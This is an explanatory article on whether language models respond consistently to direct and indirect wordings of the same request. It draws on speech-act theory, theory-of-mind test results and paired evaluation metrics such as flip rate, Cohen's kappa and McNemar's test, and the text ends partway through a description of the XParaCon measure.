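# How Consistently Language Models Respond to Different Wordings of an Indirect Request

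## What an indirect request is, and when two wordings ask for the same thing

An indirect request is a request that a speaker makes through a sentence whose form does some other job, such as asking a question or stating a fact. Take someone in a warm room who would like the window open. They could say any of these:

- "Open the window."
- "Can you open the window?"
- "I wish we had some fresh air."
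- "The air feels stuffy."

"Open the window" is a direct request because its form states what the speaker wants. "Can you open the window?" is literally a question about ability, but it is a conventional indirect request because English speakers use it so regularly to make requests that they hardly notice the question. "The air feels stuffy" is a hint. It has no requesting form, so the hearer must infer from the situation that the speaker wants something. "I wish we had some fresh air" is also a hint, though it comes closer to naming what the speaker wants.

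Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, receive requests in all these forms. Users usually ask a chat assistant for a piece of text or a step in some software, rather than a physical action such as opening a window. A user who wants a summary might write "Summarise this email", "Can you summarise this email?", "I wish this email were shorter" or "This email goes on forever". Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. They then train it further, on examples and ratings of good responses, to follow instructions instead of just continuing the text. Familiar forms of request probably appear far more often in both stages than any particular hint.

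To measure whether a model does the same thing whichever wording it receives, we first need to know what makes a sentence a request and what makes two sentences the same request.

### Two acts in one sentence

The standard account of indirect requests comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Indirect speech acts* (1979, first published in 1975). In the simplest cases a speaker means exactly what the sentence means, but Searle was interested in cases where the speaker also means something more. For example, a speaker can say "I want you to do it" as a statement about their wants and, mainly, as a request.

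So one utterance performs two acts, which Searle named by importance rather than order. As Souza (2023) explains in *The Philosophy Behind the Conversation*, the primary act is the speaker's main purpose (here, the request), and the secondary act is the literal statement or question that conveys it. Ruytenbeek notes in *Indirect Speech Acts* that when a speaker uses "Can you open the window?" to get the window open, they make a request in addition to asking about ability. In a literal reading, the hearer responds only to the secondary act, for example by saying "Yes, I can" and staying in their chair.

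Why does a question about ability work as a request when most questions don't? Searle's answer is that requesting has conditions, and the sentence touches one of them. Aziz (2025), in *Indirect Speech Acts*, a set of lecture notes, lists four. For a request to open the window they come out like this:

- **Preparatory condition:** the hearer is able to open the window.
- **Sincerity condition:** the speaker wants the hearer to open it.
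- **Propositional content condition:** the speaker is talking about a future act of the hearer, namely opening it.
- **Essential condition:** the utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to open it.

"Can you open the window?" asks about the hearer's ability, "Will you open the window?" asks whether the hearer will open it, and "I want you to open the window" states what the speaker wants. Searle also included sentences that give a reason for acting, and "The air feels stuffy" gives a reason to open the window.

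A speaker can make an indirect request by stating what they want, but can't sensibly make one by asking about it. "Do I want you to open the window?" would be a strange question, since people don't normally ask others what they themselves want. A sentence that neither addresses a condition nor gives a reason also fails as a request. Aziz's example is trying to get the salt by saying "Salt is made of sodium chloride".

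Aziz also retells a story from the Nigerian professor Ozidi Bariki. Bariki wanted tea, and his friend was holding a cup of it in his left hand, so Bariki said "I love your left hand". The friend moved the cup to his right hand. When Bariki then said "I love your right hand", the friend smiled, realized what he wanted, and told his sister "My friend wants tea", which she understood at once as an instruction to make some. The remarks about hands had plenty of context, but admiring a hand has no regular connection with the conditions for requesting tea, while reporting that someone wants tea does.

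### The inference, step by step

Searle explained how a hearer could infer the request from the question. His example was "Can you pass the salt?", asked at dinner. The following reasoning adapts his example to Ann asking Bob about the window.

1. Ann has asked Bob whether he is able to open the window.
2. Bob assumes that Ann is cooperating in the conversation, so her question has some point.
3. Nothing in the situation suggests that she is curious about his window-opening ability for its own sake.
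4. She probably knows already that he can do it.
5. So her utterance is probably not just a question, and has some further point.
6. A request makes sense only if the hearer is able to do the thing.
7. So a "yes" to Ann's question would mean that one condition for requesting Bob to open the window holds.
8. The room is warm, the window is shut, and people in warm rooms often want windows open.
9. So Ann has drawn attention to a condition for a request that she quite likely wants Bob to carry out.
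10. Since no other point is plausible, she is probably requesting that he open the window.

The steps rely on different kinds of information. Step 2 is a general assumption about conversation, which Searle took from the philosopher Paul Grice. Step 6 is a fact about requests. Steps 3, 4 and 8 are facts about this room and these people, and the conclusion in step 10 is only probable. Psychologists dispute whether hearers interpret the literal question before recognizing a familiar request like this one, but the steps are useful either way because they list the information the conclusion depends on.

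The conclusion can fail if the facts change. If Ann is a physiotherapist checking Bob's shoulder, step 3 is false, and "Can you open the window?" may be a plain question. Orsini and Brunato built pairs of Italian scenarios on this principle in *Direct and Indirect Interpretations of Speech Acts*. In one pair, Fausto and Margherita are going out to eat, and Fausto says "Puoi guidare?" ("Can you drive?"). In one version, Fausto is a bit tired, so he is presumably asking her to drive. In the other, Margherita has a headache, so he may want to know whether she is fit to drive.

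Twenty-one native speakers rated possible interpretations from 1 (not plausible) to 5 (very plausible). When the situation favoured the indirect meaning, that meaning averaged 4.64 and the literal one 2.57. When the situation was meant to favour the literal meaning, the two averages were nearly equal, at 3.60 and 3.58. So people use the situation, but the familiar form makes them favour the indirect meaning more, even when the scenario's writers intended a real question. An evaluation that treats the literal reading as the only right answer in such cases would be stricter than the human raters were.

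Hints require the listener to infer more from the situation. If Ann says "The air feels stuffy", she doesn't mention Bob, the window or any action. Bob has to work out that she dislikes stuffy air, that an open window would help, that this window is shut, and that he is the one placed to deal with it. The same is true of Searle's other worked example, in which one student proposes going to the cinema and the other replies that he has to study for an exam. As Souza sets out the steps, the first student can conclude "he is refusing" only by adding facts that the reply doesn't state: that studying takes up about as much time as the film would, that nobody can do both at once, and that accepting a proposal requires being able to carry it out.

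### A scale of directness

The most widely used way of classifying requests comes from the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which Blum-Kulka, House and Kasper published in 1989. They distinguished nine ways of making a request, from the bare imperative to the faintest hint, and grouped them into direct requests, conventional indirect requests and hints. A strong hint mentions part of what the speaker wants, such as an object the action would involve, while a mild hint mentions none of it and is a request only because of the situation.

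The four window sentences fit the scale roughly like this:

| Wording | Form | How it bears on the request | Place on the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Open the window." | Imperative | States the action | Direct |
| "Can you open the window?" | Question | Raises the hearer's ability | Conventional indirect |
| "I wish we had some fresh air." | Statement | States a want, but for a result and not for an action | Strong hint |
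| "The air feels stuffy." | Statement | Gives a reason | Mild hint |

Classifying the two hints is a judgement call. The wish is classed as a strong hint here because it mentions "fresh air", which the open window would bring in, but another coder could reasonably call both sentences mild.

Searle treats "I want you to open the window" as an indirect request because it has the form of a statement. The 1989 scale counts such plain statements of want as direct requests because they spell out the action. In a study that uses the scale, "direct" can therefore include sentences that a follower of Searle would call indirect, so anyone comparing results across studies has to look at the actual sentences.

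The scale ranks forms by how openly they express the request, not by how polite they are. The linguist Gao, who uses the project's categories to study Chinese, reports that the imperative is the least preferred way to make a request in English but the most proper and efficient way in Chinese.

### When two wordings are paraphrases

Two wordings are paraphrases when exactly the same responses, whether answers or actions, would satisfy the speaker. This definition is stricter than the ordinary one, a sentence that means about the same as another, which is too loose for measurement. Formally, let R(w, s) be the set of responses that would satisfy a speaker who uses wording w in situation s. Wordings w₁ and w₂ are paraphrases in s if R(w₁, s) = R(w₂, s).

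In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), the psychologist Herbert Clark proposed that a cooperative reply to an indirect request must at least deal with the speaker's final meaning, which is what they ultimately wanted. If someone asks "Can you tell me what time it is?", "It's six" and "Yes, I can, it's six" both meet this requirement, but "Yes, I can" alone does not. The optional "yes" is common. Clark cites a study in which a researcher asked 61 students on a Los Angeles campus this question, and 31 of them answered the literal question and gave the time as well. A scorer who treated "It's six" and "Yes, I can, it's six" as different responses would be counting a difference in courtesy, since both tell the speaker the time.

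"Do you currently have the ability to open the window?" would not work as a request in most situations. Yet by Searle's inference alone it should, because it has almost the same literal meaning as "Can you open the window?" and raises the same condition, the hearer's ability. Aziz gives the parallel example "Do you currently have the ability to provide me with tea?" and points to "please" as a test, since the word occurs naturally only in requests. "Can you please open the window?" sounds natural, but "Do you currently have the ability to please open the window?" does not. A plain "yes" is enough to satisfy the long version, but the hearer must open the window to satisfy the short one, so the two are not strict paraphrases. Searle attributed such cases to convention, since English speakers use some forms to make requests but not others that mean nearly the same.

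Hints can fail the test for a different reason, which is that R can be larger for a hint than for the direct request. If the room has a fan, switching it on may well satisfy someone who says "The air feels stuffy", but it does not satisfy someone who says "Open the window". A hearer who responds differently to the two sentences has therefore made no mistake. If the room has no fan, the door is shut against noise from the corridor, and there is only one window, the two sets may be the same. The definition mentions the situation because we can't tell from a list of sentences alone whether the hints on it are paraphrases of the direct request.

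The definition also includes pairs that many people would hesitate to call paraphrases. Clark's example "Haven't you forgotten to clean your room?" can request the cleaning and also scold the hearer for not having done it. "Haven't you forgotten to open the window?" could scold in the same way, but opening the window satisfies both it and "Open the window". Aziz notes that "Will you give me some tea?" is polite while "Are you going to give me some tea?" sounds impatient, though giving the speaker tea satisfies both. These pairs are paraphrases by the strict test. Tone deliberately doesn't count in the test, because its purpose is to decide whether the same response would be right.

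### Consistency and accuracy

Consistency is how often a model responds in the same way to paraphrases of one request, whether or not the response is right. Accuracy is how often the response is right.

A model can easily be consistent without being accurate. Suppose a model never acts on hints, and its phrasing set (the collection of wordings that an evaluation uses for each request) contains only hints. The model would score zero on accuracy but perfectly on consistency, because it would treat "The air feels stuffy", "I wish we had some fresh air", and every other request in the set as small talk.

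Two models with the same accuracy can also behave very differently. Suppose an evaluation contains ten requests, each with one direct wording, one conventional wording and two hints. Model A responds correctly to all four wordings of five requests, and for each of the other five it gives the same wrong response to all four wordings. Model B acts on the direct and conventional wordings of every request but ignores both hints. Each model is right on 20 of the 40 items, or 50%, but model A responds the same way to all four wordings of every request, and model B never does. Model A fails at certain tasks, while model B can do every task but fails when the user hints, so a developer would need to fix a different problem in each.

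If the wordings are paraphrases, a model that is always right must also be consistent, provided the scorer counts all responses that satisfy the request as the same. But a consistent model can still be wrong, like the one that ignores hints. If the wordings are not paraphrases, as with the stuffy room that has a fan, a good assistant may be right to change its response.

Many evaluations of indirect requests report accuracy alone. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 102 items in Korean and English. Each item pairs a picture of a situation with one indirect request, and the model picks the speaker's intention from four options, some of which are literal readings meant as traps. The items cover conventional indirect requests, strong hints, and a last level of mild hints or none, and accuracy fell as the requests became less direct. But the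 items at different levels are different requests in different situations, so some of the drop could come from the situations rather than the wording. Each item also has only one wording, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would change its answer if the speaker worded the same request differently.

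## Three explanations of inconsistent responses

Suppose a user pastes a long email into a chat assistant. If the user adds "Summarise this email" or "Can you summarise this email?", the assistant writes a summary. If the user adds "This email goes on forever", the assistant only agrees that long emails are tiring.

One explanation is that the model has learned which response goes with "Can you...?" and has no other way to interpret a new wording. Another is that the model usually works out what people want, but the evaluation makes it look more erratic than it is. A third is that the three sentences are slightly different requests, in which case a good assistant might be right to treat them differently. All three could be true of the same model on different requests, so the useful question is how much of the inconsistency each one explains.

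### Stored patterns

Linguists proposed long before language models existed that hearers can understand a familiar request without reasoning it out. *Two types of convention in indirect speech acts* (Morgan, 1978) distinguishes conventions of language, which give sentences their literal meanings, from conventions of usage, which govern what people use those sentences for. "Can you pass the salt?" still literally asks about ability, but English speakers have used it to ask for salt so often that hearers associate the wording itself with the request and no longer need anything like Searle's chain of steps to understand it.

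Linguists call this a short-circuited inference, and it comes in degrees. Ruytenbeek (2024) points out in *Indirectness* that English speakers associate requesting much more strongly with "Can you shut the door?" than with "Are you able to shut the door?"

A language model could easily learn the same shortcut. In ordinary text, people often respond to "Can you send me the file?" by sending the file or promising to. In the examples that developers use to teach a model to follow instructions, almost every "Can you...?" from a user is probably a request. The model could learn from these examples to comply whenever "Can you...?" appears, without working out what the speaker wants or why.

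In Morgan's account, hearers skip an inference they could still make if they needed to. On the stored-pattern explanation, however, the model has only the shortcut, so it fails when a user's wording doesn't match a familiar form.

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, argues that when a model can answer a question in one wording but not another, its success may come from memorising answer patterns that go with particular phrasings. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, raise the same worry about indirect speech such as "Can you open the window?", suggesting that models may have passed earlier tests through shallow statistical associations, without reasoning about the speaker's beliefs and intentions. Choi's inference needs more support, because inconsistency alone doesn't show that memorisation caused it. The RoParQ benchmark also can't be used to estimate how common inconsistency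 is, because it deliberately keeps only questions that a small model answered well in some wordings and badly in others.

Language models may respond inconsistently because some wordings were more common in their training data than others. A model assigns a probability to any piece of text, which researchers can use as a rough measure of how familiar the wording is to the model. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen et al., 2022) reported that models tended to do a task better when they assigned the instruction a higher probability. The experiments used models that are now several generations old, and they varied the wording of task instructions rather than indirect requests. If the finding carries over, a model should do best on "Can you open the window?", worse on "Is it possible for you to open the window?", and worst on a hint unlike anything in its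 training data.

A drop of that kind would be weak evidence by itself, because rare wordings usually differ from common ones in other ways. "The air feels stuffy" is a rarer way to ask for an open window than "Can you open the window?", but it is also less explicit, so even a hearer who is very good at inference has more to infer. A fairer test would keep the wordings equally explicit and vary only their familiarity, such as by comparing "Can you open the window?" with "Would it be within your power to open the window?"

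"Familiar" can also mean either that a form is common or that it is usually a request when it occurs. In *Indirect request processing, sentence types and illocutionary forces*, Ruytenbeek, Ostashchenko and Kissine (2017) counted uses of two French forms in texts written since 1900. The more common of the two was also the more reliable sign of a request. "Pouvez-vous...?" ("Can you...?") appeared 365 times, and 71% of those uses were requests, while "Est-il possible de...?" ("Is it possible to...?") appeared 63 times, and 16% were requests.

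A rare wording can be used for requests more consistently than a common one. The blog post *Clark* (2012), a commentary on Herbert Clark's paper about replies to indirect requests, includes a small count from a collection of academic speech. Among 55 randomly chosen cases of "can you", the blogger found 17 requests and 17 literal questions, and the rest were unclear or irrelevant. "Would you mind...?" appeared only nine times in the whole collection, all of them requests. One person classified a small number of examples, so the exact figures don't matter much. Still, a model would presumably learn a stronger link between a wording and a response when the wording nearly always gets that response. A model that relies on stored patterns might therefore do better on the rarer "Would you mind...?", and a researcher who only checked whether performance falls with rarity would miss this effect.

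Hints can be familiar too. Linguists have used "It's cold in here" as their standard example of a hint for decades, so a model has probably seen it many times alongside an explanation that the speaker wants someone to shut a window or turn on the heating. A correct response to such a well-known hint is therefore weak evidence that the model inferred the request. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe a related problem, "training away", in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. Developers can use new test items to update a model, which makes it appear more sophisticated without changing its underlying computations.

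The clearest prediction of the stored-pattern explanation is that changing the facts of the situation should not change the response, because the form alone triggers it. Lombardi and Lenci give the example of a window with a broken handle. If both people know about the handle, "Can you open the window?" is most naturally a real question about whether the window still opens. A model that relies only on the form would treat it as a request anyway. Experiments that vary the situation in this way test the explanation more directly than counting successes on different forms.

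### How much one failure shows

The case for stored patterns often rests on a few striking failures, so it needs a reason to weigh them more heavily than many successes. Ullman (2023) gave one in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and know. It matters for indirect requests because recognizing a hint usually means working out something about what the speaker wants.

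The psychologist Michal Kosinski had reported that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, could pass tests that psychologists use to measure this ability in children. In one story, a bag contains popcorn but is labeled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but can't see inside. When asked to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", the model gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%.

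Ullman then changed the story so that Sam should no longer be fooled. In one version, the bag was transparent. In others, Sam couldn't read, or a friend had told her about the popcorn and she believed the friend, or she had filled the bag and written the label herself. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability between 87% and 98%.

To explain why these failures matter so much, Ullman compares the model to a machine that someone claims has learned to multiply. The machine answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score is over 99%, but the one failure suggests that it memorised the small products, because a general method would also work on larger numbers. Ullman concludes that failures like this should outweigh average success. By the same reasoning, a model that acts on a hundred "Can you...?" requests but ignores a clear,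 unfamiliar hint has probably not learned a general way of working out what people want.

In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, Jones, Trott and Bergen give one reason for caution. They note that Ullman tried eight alterations but didn't test them on people or on a larger sample of stories. Without human results, we don't know how often people would make mistakes on the same items.

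In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) modified the transparent-container story in small steps, each of which tested a different reason for the models' failure. Their results suggest that models often do badly because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. A model could lack this common sense about containers and still reason well about beliefs. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, also accept that deliberately difficult items can end up testing general reasoning instead of theory of mind alone.

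The multiplication example has a similar weakness. Many people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. Failing an item shows that someone lacks the method only if people who have the method would reliably get that item right. With "The air feels stuffy", an evaluator could ask the model separately whether the window is shut and whether opening it would help. If the model answers both correctly and still doesn't respond to the hint, a missing fact no longer explains the failure well.

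Another of Ullman's alterations is harder to explain away because the reader doesn't need any extra common sense about containers. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves the room. Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. Then both return. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, although Mark moved it himself. Ullman suggests that the model may have picked up a pattern from similar stories, in which a character looks for something in the wrong place.

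An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported that, with the transparent bag, the model also gave the wrong answer to a second question, about what Sam loves eating. Ullman later corrected this result after tracing it to an accidental double space in the text. The model favoured "chocolate" with the double space and "popcorn" with a single space. The extra space doesn't change what the text means, so the model was clearly sensitive to something other than meaning. But an evaluator who had seen only one version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about transparent bags, and defenders of the next explanation worry about this kind of mistake.

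### Inference measured badly

On this explanation, models recover the request from most wordings, and faults in the evaluation account for much of the inconsistency that researchers report.

Some of these faults come from scoring. Suppose a user says "I wish this email were shorter" and the model replies "Would you like me to summarise it?" The model has worked out what the user probably wants but hasn't written the summary. A scorer who accepts only a finished summary would fail it, just as they would fail a model that took the remark as small talk. That may be reasonable if the evaluation tests whether models complete tasks, but it's misleading if it tests whether they understand requests.

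Chance also produces inconsistency. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can respond differently to the same message. If a model acts on a request 90% of the time, whatever the wording, and each attempt is independent, an evaluator who tries each request once in each of two wordings will see different outcomes on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the requests. With four wordings, all four outcomes will match only 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ ≈ 66% of the time, so about a third of the requests would look inconsistent even though the wording had no effect. To separate chance from wording, the evaluator has to repeat the same wording several times and see how much the responses vary.

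Bad paraphrases are a third source of inconsistent responses. Researchers often have other language models write the rewordings, as Choi did with two commercial models. If a rewording drops a detail or changes what the user wants, the model under test may correctly give a different response and still be scored as inconsistent.

But high scores don't prove the explanation right, because a model could respond perfectly to every common form of request by using stored patterns. Hu and colleagues distinguish a model that gives the same answers as people from one that reaches them by the same kind of computation. They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on someone's forehead and watches whether they touch it when they see their reflection. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass without recognizing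 itself.

Defenders of this explanation need to show that the gap between direct and indirect wordings shrinks when researchers accept every satisfactory response, repeat each trial and check the paraphrases. They also need to show that models act on unfamiliar wordings when the situation makes the request clear. The second result matters more for deciding between this explanation and stored patterns, because better scoring could also raise the score of a model that only knows common forms. Scoring studies can measure the size of the errors, but they can't by themselves show how the model reached its answers.

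### Different meanings

The last explanation is that the responses may not have needed to be the same. People often have reasons for not asking directly, and some of those reasons change what a good response would be.

Ruytenbeek describes several reasons for making a request indirectly. "Can you shut the door?" makes it easier for the hearer to decline than "Shut the door" does. A speaker who says "It's cold in here" can avoid committing to a request at all and, if the hearer objects, can say that it was only a remark about the temperature. People use this deniability when they offer bribes or make sexual advances, where an open request could be risky. A speaker can also use a remark about the cold to express annoyance and make a request at the same time, and the hearer has to decide how much weight to give each.

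As the stuffy room with a fan showed, more actions may satisfy a hint than a direct request. A hint can also leave real doubt about whether the speaker wants any action. A sensible hearer would weigh that doubt against the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the speaker wants the action, b the benefit of doing it if they do, and c the cost of doing it if they don't, with doing nothing counted as zero. Acting is then better on average when

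pb > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c / (b + c).

Suppose a direct request makes p equal to 0.99 and a hint makes it 0.7. Opening a window is easy to undo, so let b and c be equal. The threshold is then 0.5, and the hearer should act on both wordings. But suppose a user tells an email assistant "My inbox is a mess", and the assistant could respond by deleting old messages. If an unwanted deletion does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is 0.9. The assistant should delete the messages if the user tells it to, but ask first if the user only hints. It has understood both wordings, and it responds differently because the hint is weaker evidence that the user wants the messages deleted. An evaluation that counted only deletion as correct would mark asking first as a failure, even though it is the better response to the hint.

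These numbers are invented, and people would disagree about the real ones, so this explanation predicts that people will vary on the same items. It also predicts that models will vary on requests that divide people, and more often when a mistake would be serious. If nearly everyone treats two wordings as the same request and the model doesn't, a difference in meaning is not a good explanation. For example, it can't account for the effect of Ullman's double space.

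This explanation is easy to abuse. Almost any two sentences differ slightly in meaning, so after a model fails, someone can usually argue that the wordings weren't quite equivalent. Researchers can guard against this by collecting human responses before they look at the model's results.

### Whether people work out the literal meaning first

Since the 1970s, psychologists have had a similar argument about how people understand indirect requests. When Ann says "Can you open the window?", does Bob have to understand it as a question about his ability before he can understand it as a request?

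On the traditional, literal-first view, as described in *Marcelo Dascal and the Literal Meaning Debates* (2002), hearers must analyse the literal meaning of an utterance, and always do so before they reach any other meaning. Clark and Lucy (1975) reported an experiment supporting this view in *Understanding what is meant from what is said*. Searle's steps for interpreting an indirect request look like a description of the same process, but Ruytenbeek notes that Searle offered them as a reconstruction of the reasoning and not as a psychological theory.

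The psychologist Raymond Gibbs challenged the literal-first view in experiments published in 1979 and 1983. In the 1979 experiment, people read short stories that ended with a sentence such as "Must you open the window?" Depending on the story, this was either a literal question or a request to leave the window shut. They then judged whether another sentence was a good paraphrase. Without a story, people judged the paraphrase of the question, "Need you open the window?", faster than the paraphrase of the request, "Do not open the window." When a story came first, they judged the paraphrase of the request faster. The later work included sentences such as "Can't you be friendly?" Again, people didn't need longer to understand the request than the literal question, and in contexts that favoured the request, the literal question took longer.

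If people had to interpret the literal question before recognising the request, they should have taken longer to understand the request. Gibbs argued in *A new look at literal meaning in understanding what is said* (2002) that most of the research supports direct access, the view that with enough context, people understand what a speaker means without first analysing the complete literal meaning. Giora (1997) set out the direct-access claims and proposed an alternative, the graded salience hypothesis, which holds that the most familiar meaning comes to mind first, whether or not it is literal.

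Gibbs's evidence has limits. Ruytenbeek and colleagues point out that the contexts pushed people towards the request from the start, and that the experiments didn't compare indirect requests with plain imperatives. The experiments also used only highly conventional forms. The blog post *Clark* adds that "Can't you be friendly?" is odd as a literal question, and that the stories didn't clearly rule out a request.

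Ruytenbeek and colleagues designed an experiment to deal with these problems. Forty-one French-speaking students looked at a grid of coloured shapes with "yes" and "no" buttons underneath, and listened to sentences such as "Can you move the red circle to the left of the yellow rectangle?" When the move was possible, they could take the sentence as a question and click "yes", or take it as a request and move the circle. The researchers recorded how long the students took and where they looked.

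Students who treated the sentence as a request took about 3.0 seconds for "Can you...?", 2.9 seconds for "Is it possible to...?" and 2.8 seconds for an imperative, but the differences were not statistically significant. They hardly looked at the buttons before moving a shape, so they don't seem to have considered answering the question first. This was true even for "Is it possible to...?", which French writers seldom use as a request.

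This result shows why we can't infer from a quick response whether a hearer used a stored pattern. If only stored patterns were fast, hearers should have taken longer to understand the less conventional form than the imperative, but they didn't. Bob could skip the literal question either by recalling that "Can you...?" means a request, or by combining Ann's words with what he knows about the warm room to arrive at the request in one step. Both would be fast, but only the second uses the situation. The psychologists mainly disagreed about whether hearers work out the literal meaning first, while the dispute about models is over whether the response depends on the situation.

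Other evidence from people also leaves open whether hearers recall an interpretation or infer it. Murphy and Shapiro (1993), in *Can You Answer a Question for Me?*, found that people respond equally quickly to sentences with one plausible meaning and sentences with two. They concluded that hearers derive a single plausible interpretation, which could happen either way. Orsini and Brunato read their Italian ratings as support for Gibbs, but ratings show which interpretation people chose and little about how they reached it.

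Hearers' replies are no more decisive. Clark took replies such as "Yes, it's four o'clock" as a sign that people had processed the literal question. But people also give the same reply to "Would you mind telling me what time it is?", where the literal answer should be "no". Gibbs thought the "yes" was simply polite. When a model begins its reply with "Yes, of course", that may likewise be a stock phrase.

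Speed is an even worse guide with language models, because a standard model does roughly the same amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces, whether the request is familiar or not.

A hearer could also use both a stored pattern and inference. In *Two Constraints on Speech Act Ambiguity* (1989), Hinkelman and Allen proposed a computer model that works this way. Features of the sentence, such as its verb form and adverbs, suggest several possible interpretations. The system then reasons about the speaker's plans to remove any that don't fit. It can reason further if necessary, but doesn't have to for familiar forms. It would easily recognize "Can you pass the salt?" as a request, and could still reject that reading when the situation ruled it out. Finding a stored pattern in a language model therefore doesn't show that the model can't infer.

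Cases where one ability works and the other fails are more informative. The chapter *Conventionalization in indirect speech acts* (2011) applies this idea to autism. If the main pragmatic difficulty in autism is reading speakers' minds, autistic people should fail only at inferences about what speakers believe or intend. They should have no special trouble with "Can you pass the salt?" if it is a convention. A language model that handled every conventional request but failed on clear, new hints would show the same split, which would be good evidence that it relies on stored patterns.

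### Predictions that separate the explanations

A lower score on hints than on "Can you...?" requests fits all three explanations, since hints are less familiar, harder to score and less certain to be requests. The observations in the last column would better distinguish between the explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored patterns | Performance falls as wordings become less familiar, even when they are equally explicit. Responses to a familiar form stay the same when the situation changes. | The model acts on new hints, and treats "Can you...?" as a real question when the situation calls for it. |
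| Inference measured badly | The gap shrinks with fair scoring, repeated trials and checked paraphrases. Unfamiliar wordings work when the situation is clear. | A large gap remains after these corrections, on wordings that people find clear. |
| Different meanings | People vary on the same items, and models vary most where people do. | People respond alike to two wordings, but the model does not. |

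## How sensitivity to wording is measured

Researchers usually measure the effect of wording with a paired design. They give a model the same task in two or more wordings, hold everything else constant, and judge every response against the same expected outcome. Without pairing, differences between the tasks could explain the results, as they could in the picture test by Kim and colleagues.

Pairing also lets researchers see how the result on each task changed with the wording. They can summarize these changes as a single number in many ways, and a model can look stable on one measure and erratic on another.

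### Two wordings of one hundred tasks

Suppose an evaluator gives an assistant 100 tasks, each once in a direct wording and once in an indirect wording that asks for the same thing. The results are:

| | Succeeds with indirect wording | Fails with indirect wording | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds with direct wording | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Fails with direct wording | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

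The assistant's accuracy is 90% with the direct wording and 80% with the indirect one. From those two figures alone, it would be natural to think that the indirect wording cost the assistant ten tasks and made no other difference. In fact the assistant lost 14 tasks and gained four. The four gains cancel four of the losses, so accuracy hides them, but the flip rate counts changes in both directions:

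flip rate = (14 + 4) / 100 = 18%.

More generally, if b tasks out of n succeed only with the direct wording and c only with the indirect one, the accuracy gap is (b − c)/n and the flip rate is (b + c)/n. With accuracies of 90% and 80%, the flip rate could be as low as 10%, if c is 0, or as high as 30%, if no task fails with both wordings.

If the assistant's only problem were missing indirect requests, it should almost never do better with the indirect wording than with the direct one. The four reverse flips, where it did, suggest that something else is involved, perhaps chance or some detail in those direct wordings that misled the assistant.

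The outcomes match on 82 of the 100 tasks. That sounds high, but two sets of outcomes that are both mostly successes will often match even if they have nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. If the outcomes under the two wordings were unrelated, they would match on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of tasks. Kappa is the agreement above that level, as a share of the most there could be:

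κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.31.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than unrelated outcomes would produce. Kappa can be misleading when a model nearly always succeeds. If a model succeeds on 98 of 100 tasks with each of two wordings but fails on a different two tasks each time, its outcomes match on 96% of tasks, yet kappa is slightly below zero. Readers also need the flip rate to see that the model's outcomes rarely change with the wording.

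Could the ten-point gap in accuracy be luck? McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, answers this using only the 18 flips, since the other 82 tasks don't favour either wording. If neither wording worked better on average, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 is

p = 2 × [C(18,0) + C(18,1) + C(18,2) + C(18,3) + C(18,4)] / 2¹⁸ = 2 × 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 0.03,

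where C(18,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 18 flips. This is fairly good evidence that the direct wording works better on average. But if the flips had split 9 to 9, the flip rate would still be 18% and p would be 1. McNemar's test can't detect a change of wording that helps on some tasks and hurts on just as many others.

### Measures for more than two wordings

More wordings allow more ways to summarise the results. Let rᵢⱼ be 1 if the model succeeds on task i with wording j, and 0 if it fails. Let Aⱼ be its accuracy with wording j over all n tasks. SD is the standard deviation, which measures how far numbers typically lie from their average.

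| Measure | Formula | Result in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-to-worst spread | maxⱼ Aⱼ − minⱼ Aⱼ | 10 points |
| Accuracy with the worst wording | minⱼ Aⱼ | 80% |
| Success with every wording | (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ rᵢⱼ | 76% |
| SD of accuracy across wordings | SDⱼ(Aⱼ) | 0.05 |
| Average SD within a task | (1/n) Σᵢ SDⱼ(rᵢⱼ) | 0.09 |

Researchers can calculate a worst-wording score in two ways. They can use the one wording that does worst over the whole evaluation, which gives 80% here, or the worst wording of each task, which gives 76%. The second is closer to what a user needs to know, since users don't all have trouble with the same wording. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark for finding the worst wording of each request. Even strong models did much worse with that wording, which was often hard to predict.

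The two standard deviations also differ in how they treat flips in opposite directions. These flips cancel in the SD of accuracy, as they do in the accuracy gap, so that SD would be zero if the 18 flips had split 9 to 9. The average SD within a task would still be 0.09, because it counts every flip.

XParaCon, the measure that Choi introduced with the RoParQ benchmark, belongs to the second kind. Choi asks each multiple-choice question in three wordings and shuffles the answer options into eight orders for each. A model's accuracy on one wording of one question is the share of those eight versions that it gets right. Choi takes the standard deviation of the three accuracies for each question, averages it over all n questions, and converts the average to a logarithm:

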